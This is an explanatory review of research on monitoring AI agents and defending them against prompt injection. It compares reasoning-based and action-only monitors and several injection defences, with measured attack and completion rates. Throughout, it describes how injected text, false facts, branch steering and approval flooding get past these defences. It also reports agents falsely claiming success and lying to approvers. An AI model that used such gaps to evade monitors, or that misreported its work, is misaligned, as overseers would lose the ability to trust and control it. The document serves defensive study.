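Organizations sometimes need to check old trajectories against a rule that didn't exist when the agent acted. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) used one model to turn each trajectory into a factual account of about 1,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This model was given none of the rules. A second model then checked the account against each new rule, without access to the original trajectory.

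The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that a violating trajectory gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, where 0.5 is chance. On rules that combine several facts, a model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.777 with the accounts and 0.706 with the full trajectories. A model with 31 billion parameters scored 0.713 with the full trajectories. Most of the gain from using accounts came from a single rule, against emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. Checking eight rules with the accounts used about a fifth as many tokens as rereading each trajectory eight times, but checking a single rule used slightly more tokens than reading the trajectory once.

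Adding the full log of actions to the account lowered accuracy on these rules from 0.777 to 0.691. The smaller model largely caught up when it had to list the relevant actions before judging the full trajectory, so part of the problem seems to be finding the evidence.

A short account can also omit the evidence. On computer-use tasks, where the evidence was often in long files and command outputs, scores were 0.770 with the accounts and 0.896 with the full trajectories. Scores were also lower with the accounts for rules about what a message said. An audit of the invoice case might have both problems, since the violation is in the contents of an attachment. In another set of tasks, the accounts often didn't record whether the user or the agent had taken an action, which led to false accusations. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original trajectories and letting a person review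 them before any serious decision.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

None of the three commercial reviewers reads the agent's hidden reasoning, the text that many models write before they act. Research at OpenAI suggests that they are missing useful evidence. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, compared monitors that read only this reasoning, monitors that read only tool calls, tool results and final answers, and monitors that read everything. They scored each monitor as follows:

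score = share of positive cases detected × share of negative cases cleared

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.81. Across 24 test environments, monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that read only actions and answers, and monitors that read everything generally did best. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports an advantage from reading the reasoning in almost every setting.

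Some of these tests come close to measuring whether a monitor can tell that the context steered a model. Researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint about the answer, and ask the monitor whether the addition influenced the model. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then have caused at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the answers that match the hint. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the hint caused it, much as no single trajectory can prove a relational violation. A monitor therefore gets the full detection score if it flags at least 71% of the matching answers.

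Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Asking models a follow-up question also helped, but much of the benefit came from reading the reasoning behind their replies, which revealed more than the replies themselves. When a model's tools failed and it falsely claimed success, monitors often found no sign of the lie in its reasoning, probably because the lie took no planning. Reading reasoning could also lose its advantage if future training leads models to reason less openly.

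*Monitoring Monitorability* tested models that are now about a year old, but a newer paper, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), also found that action-only monitors did much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning. It tested small models that run the same layers repeatedly. In several examples, the model's reasoning plainly stated a link to a supplied cue, but its final answer left that link out.

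However, reading the agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse when the agent believes something false. For example, when Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of its actions once the monitor could no longer read the reasoning. In many of OpenAI's tests, the model knows it is cheating or following a hint and often writes that down, but an agent that believes a vendor's note may write only that it is sending the auditor the right file.

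Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. An action check can stop a harmful call even if the agent's reasoning conceals its purpose, and a reasoning monitor can detect a bad purpose behind a call that looks harmless. Control evaluations, which treat the agent as a possible adversary, usually run the check with a classifier that receives some part of the agent's work, such as its prompt, actions, proposed output or internal activity.

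In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) reports that the company's internal monitor reads the agents' tool use and hidden reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's Auto-review can stop an action before it runs, but it does not have access to that reasoning.

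## Tests of checks on inputs, plans and data flows

Developers can also add checks before the agent proposes an action, by screening what the agent reads, making it plan before it reads anything, or tracking data as it moves between tools. Some of these checks block nearly every attack, but the strictest ones also prevent the agent from doing most of its work.

Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences on their 90 cases. In each case, planted text tampers with the user's own task, for example by giving a false refund amount. The figures are averages over five models.

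| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, screening only | Removes text that looks like an injection | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
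| DRIFT, full | Also checks calls against a plan made from the request | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | Checks calls against rules that a model writes for the task | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | Requires support for each consequential call in the request or in text that seems normal | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance and tracks where each value came from | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

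DRIFT's screening gave the best balance. Checking calls against a plan added nothing, because these attacks rarely need an unexpected tool. In the two models examined more closely, DRIFT's and Progent's checks blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful calls, and none of those blocks came from checking which tool the agent was using. CaMeL's 1.3% is probably due in part to how little it completed, which left fewer actions, such as refunds, for an attack to alter.

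### Screening text before the agent reads it

A scanner can examine each tool result before it enters the agent's context, as Claude Code's does. What the scanner does with a suspicious result largely determines how much useful work the agent can still complete.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 60 tasks that each include at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. Without a scanner, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 53.3% of tasks when there was no attack, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. ProtectAI's scanner cut successful attacks to 0.9%, but the agent completed no tasks because the scanner could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. With Meta's PromptGuard 2, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks without an attack but only 20.8% under attack, and 27.2% of attacks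 still succeeded. When PromptGuard 2 detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including anything the agent needed from it.

Removing only the hostile passage seems to work much better. In a comparison in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence. That fell to 7.5% with either PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and cut out injected instructions, or a smaller classifier. But the agent completed 90% of tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so the test probably had only about 40 cases, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in completed tasks.

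Scanners are much worse at catching false facts than at catching instructions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, DRIFT's scanner completely removed 78% to 85% of the passages that told the agent what outcome to pursue, such as "Issue a refund of $1,074.99." It completely removed only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure, such as "The authorized refund total is $1,074.99." With the scanner on, the instructions succeeded 2.4% of the time, while false claims about the current state of affairs succeeded 12.1% of the time.

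The second sentence looks like an ordinary record. It is suspicious only if you know that the user told the agent to take the amount from the platform's order record, not from the buyer. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that scanners check whether a source has the authority to settle the decision it could influence. That could help when the user has named the right source, as in all 90 cases. It would not help when the lie concerns something the source is entitled to report. If the user asks for the buyer's stated reason for a refund, and the buyer lies about the damage, only independent evidence can expose the lie.

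### Fixed tool descriptions, permitted sites and session limits

An application can also check whether a tool's description has changed since the user approved it. It stores a fingerprint of the tool's name, description and parameters at approval, and compares it with the current version before each use. Any change suspends the tool until the user approves it again. This would catch the rewritten description in the quarterly report example, but it would require about three times as many new approvals as the narrower rule that Ameur and colleagues propose. It also would not protect against a description that was already misleading when the user approved it, or a server that changes what a tool does without changing its description.

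Chrome restricts the sites its agent can use through a design Google calls Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps a list of sites the agent may read and a list of sites where it may also click and type. A relevance check decides which new sites to add. If a user asks the agent to buy running shoes, a hostile shop page should not be able to make it open the user's bank account, because the bank has nothing to do with shoes. A false review on a permitted site can still change which shoes the agent buys. Parker's account of the design gives no figures for attacks stopped or tasks completed.

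Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an unsupervised agent to two of three properties in one session: reading untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads vendors' notes, sees private invoices and sends email. The rule would therefore require a person or some other reliable check to supervise it, but the approver still can't see what is in report.csv. The user could avoid the need for supervision by sending the email personally.

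The Rule of Two is a design guideline, so it has no attack rate of its own. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads false inspection summaries and can close building permits could close the wrong permit without any private data. Starting a new session removes hostile text only if the agent's memory does not carry it over.

### Making the plan before reading anything

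In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent writes its plan from the user's request and then carries it out unchanged. For example, the invoice agent might plan to open the invoices, add up the totals and email them to the auditor. If it writes this plan before it opens the vendor's note, the note cannot add a step that copies raw rows. If it reads the note first, the plan may already include "attach the invoice details", and a user who approves the plan also approves the attacker's step.

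Approving a plan is therefore most useful when the agent writes the plan before its context is steered and cannot revise it afterwards. Claude Code's plan mode does not meet the first condition, because the agent explores files before it writes the plan.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, enforces the order in software. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the division of labour. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees untrusted tool results. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the invoice task, a simplified program might be:

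```
invoices = read_invoices()
notes = read_vendor_notes()
corrections = ask_quarantined_model("List corrected amounts", notes)
totals = add_up(invoices, corrections)
send_email(auditor, totals)
```

The program is written before anyone opens the vendor's note. On the third line, the interpreter gives the note to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return data in the requested form. If the note contains an instruction to send raw rows to the auditor, the instruction has no effect, because the quarantined model cannot send anything and the privileged model never reads the note. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such designs, untrusted text can affect a fixed plan only by changing the values the plan uses.

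Here, one of those values is the list of corrections, and a false correction would change the totals without adding or removing a step. CaMeL's second layer is meant to deal with this. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a Python policy checks the labels on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

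In this case, the label would show that the totals depend partly on the vendor's note. A strict policy would block them even if the correction was genuine, while a lenient one would allow them to be sent even if it was false. The choice of policy also matters in a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), where the agent takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The policy there requires a trusted subject and body but allows an untrusted recipient. The right message is sent despite an injection, but a stricter policy on recipients would have blocked it.

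Refusing a call can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a case where an attacker who sees a refused call's arguments can learn about the private notes used to compute them. The refused tool's name alone reveals nothing in that case.

Having the whole plan in advance makes another kind of check possible. A monitor that watches actions cannot enforce "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated", which is not a safety property. Nikolaou and colleagues check the program itself before it runs, using rules such as:

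AG(create ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". If some path through the program creates a ticket and then ends, their checker reports that path and prompts the privileged model to fix the plan. In a test with seven unsafe plans for a security team, it caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They designed most of the seven to break rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the test shows what the added check can do but not how often agents need it.

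They also ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 cases, the program didn't do what the user wanted, with or without their added checks, and they expect stronger planning models to do better. But in 17 cases both systems refused the plan on security grounds, and a better planner may not help if the task requires untrusted data.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks and completed 27.5% of tasks. It completed about 13%, 28% and 51% of tasks in three tests, including this one, so a single figure for its effect on task completion would be misleading. Partial copies of CaMeL can also be much weaker. *INFUSE* tested a gate on shell commands with a policy fixed by the user's request, but without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model. The gate barely changed the attack success rate.

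### When the right plan depends on what the agent finds

If a user asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, nobody can write the program without reading the list. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the difference formally. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data the agent finds is d. The task is data independent if

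⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

A task does not depend on the data if at least one sequence of actions works whatever the agent finds. By this definition, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on the data, mostly in banking and office chat. Li and colleagues used a narrower definition, tasks that need replanning, and counted only 6 in AgentDojo when they built AgentDyn. They designed all 60 of AgentDyn's tasks to need replanning, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. No attacks succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of CaMeL's security because the agent finished no tasks.

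DRIFT lets an agent depart from its initial plan after a further check, which recovered some of the lost task completions. On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o agent with DRIFT completed 30.0% of tasks without attacks and 27.1% under attack, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. The undefended agent completed more than half of the tasks.

A planner can also write branches for situations it expects. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had been able to do, the planned version succeeded on the first attempt 28% of the time and at least once in five attempts 57% of the time. With five attempts, a user would need a way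 to tell which one had worked.

Approving such a plan would be demanding because the user would have to read 213 lines, and about half of the plan is fallbacks that do not run on a given occasion.

An attacker can also influence which branch of a fixed plan the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one experiment, an advertisement resembled a cookie notice, and the plan already contained steps for dealing with cookie notices. The agent clicked the advertisement and went to another site. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, or asking a second model, did not reliably prevent the attacks.

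### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop and labels everything in it. One label marks whether data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on all its sources, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carla another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

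FIDES also labels the agent's context, which becomes untrusted once the agent reads an outside email. The policy then blocks consequential calls. To avoid blocking most useful work, FIDES puts untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the planning model needs information from the text, it can query a quarantined model that answers in a restricted form. For example, an agent that handles meeting requests can check whether an email contains one, receive only yes or no, and pass the details unread to the calendar. A hostile email can still make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions to the planning model.

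Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion figures below are simple averages over its four groups of tasks, and the attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy | 21 | 61% |
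| FIDES with policy | 0 | 50% |

The blocking came from the policy, and the hidden variables let the agent complete some of the tasks it would otherwise have lost. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same policy.

Costa and colleagues got these zeros after marking as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker could reach. They also excluded attacks that changed the wording of an output without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. For instance, an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and FIDES would send it. A stricter policy could require the content of every message to be trusted, but that would also stop the agent from sending accurate summaries of outside emails.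 FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a description that steers the agent toward the wrong provider.

### The invoice case with a record of lineage

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind their consent ledger, which records what each file was made from. If the agent writes a file z′ using inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file's lineage L must include everything in the lineage of those inputs:

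L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

In the invoice case, the agent opens the raw invoices and copies rows into report.csv, so they become part of the file's lineage. Renaming the file or copying it into another one would not remove them from the lineage. When the agent asks to email report.csv, the monitor determines that this would send the auditor a file built from raw rows. It compares this with "summary totals only" and finds a violation. The check doesn't depend on recognizing the vendor's note as hostile or on knowing why the agent copied the rows.

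Checking lineage alone would also flag a legitimate file, because its totals come from the same invoices. The monitor must therefore distinguish a file made by adding up rows from one made by copying them. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", and in the tests a gate blocked unknown actions as well as violations.

The tests used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with 120 hostile and 120 harmless runs for each setting.

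| Agent | Gate | Hostile runs with an unsafe effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

On a separate set of scripted checkpoints, the gate would have stopped 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 harmless actions. Its rates of missed violations and false alarms add up to about 0.12. The same sum was 0.38 for the volunteers who used the ledger, although on a different set of decisions.

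Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor with parts removed. The full monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without the links between files it detected 48, and without the user's restriction it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. Without its accumulated record of earlier steps it detected 16. This is good evidence that keeping this record helps, because the rest of the monitor stayed the same.

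When the researchers withheld part of the log, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 violations. The number of runs with unsafe effects rose only from 6 to 8 out of 120, because the gate blocked actions it could not assess. But the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83.3% with full records to 76.7%. An attack strategy tailored to the monitor, though fixed in advance, doubled the number of runs with unsafe effects from 6 to 12.

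These results come from 24 scripted pairs of scenarios, each run five times, with agents far weaker than current ones. In an ordinary office, a script could read a file without leaving a record, and someone would have to translate the user's restriction into a rule the monitor can check. The monitor also would not catch the error if the agent left out an invoice because the vendor's note falsely said it had been cancelled. The auditor would still receive summary totals, as the user wanted, but the totals would be wrong.

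### Learning which sources may decide what

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to make this kind of judgment instead of writing a policy. The model separates the user's request and the company's rules from what the agent has read since, and chooses between the agent's proposal and an alternative. If the user asks to pay account B and an invoice contains an instruction to pay account C, the agent may take the amount from the invoice but not the recipient.

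On AgentDojo, with an agent built on Gemma 4, 0.28% of attacks succeeded. The agent completed 87.6% of tasks without attacks and 85.4% with them. With DRIFT, 0.32% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 84.5% of tasks without attacks and 81.0% with them. Both combined security and task completion much better than CaMeL or FIDES did, but the type of attack matters a great deal. DRIFT let through 7.0% of attacks in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the attacks concerned details of the user's own task.

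PROVISO also had an advantage on AgentDojo that most real approvers lack: it compared two complete runs of the task in a copy of the environment and picked one. A company can't, for example, try out a payment to an outside supplier and then take it back. The system also needs training on labelled outcomes for each setting. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed against it. Since their rule lets outside documents supply amounts, an invoice that overstates what the user owes could pass.

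### Tying approval to the exact action

Approval can also fail because the request misdescribes the action, or because the action changes after the user approves it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could test this.

One proposed remedy is a gateway on a separate computer. It stores the agent's call, builds the approval card from the call's actual arguments, and asks the user's phone to sign a fingerprint of them. It then runs only the stored call. Substituting another call after approval worked every time when the approval covered a whole session rather than a particular call, but never worked with the gateway.

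Building the card from the call also helps the approver. Fifteen current language models judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests based on either the agent's description or the card.

| What the model saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card built from the call | 98% | 16% |

The sum of the error rates fell from 0.70 to 0.18. Even a better approver could not have judged every request correctly from the descriptions, because one harmful request and one harmless request had exactly the same wording. Most of the wrong refusals came from placeholder text in the test messages, and without them the wrong refusal rate would have been about 2%.

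No people took part in these experiments. In a simulation based on AgentDojo, the agent lied about what it was doing. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% of the time when the approver compared the card with the task. The card also showed the agent's explanation, and if the approver believed it, the rate returned to 54%. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. All 97 harmless tasks went through, but the test replayed correct calls, so this shows only that the gateway did not interfere with them.

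Signing on a phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the user's computer, though none of the experiments tampered with the computer's display. Flooding the approver with requests worked 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on how many the agent could send.

In the invoice case, the card would accurately show an email to the auditor with report.csv attached, but not where the file's contents came from.
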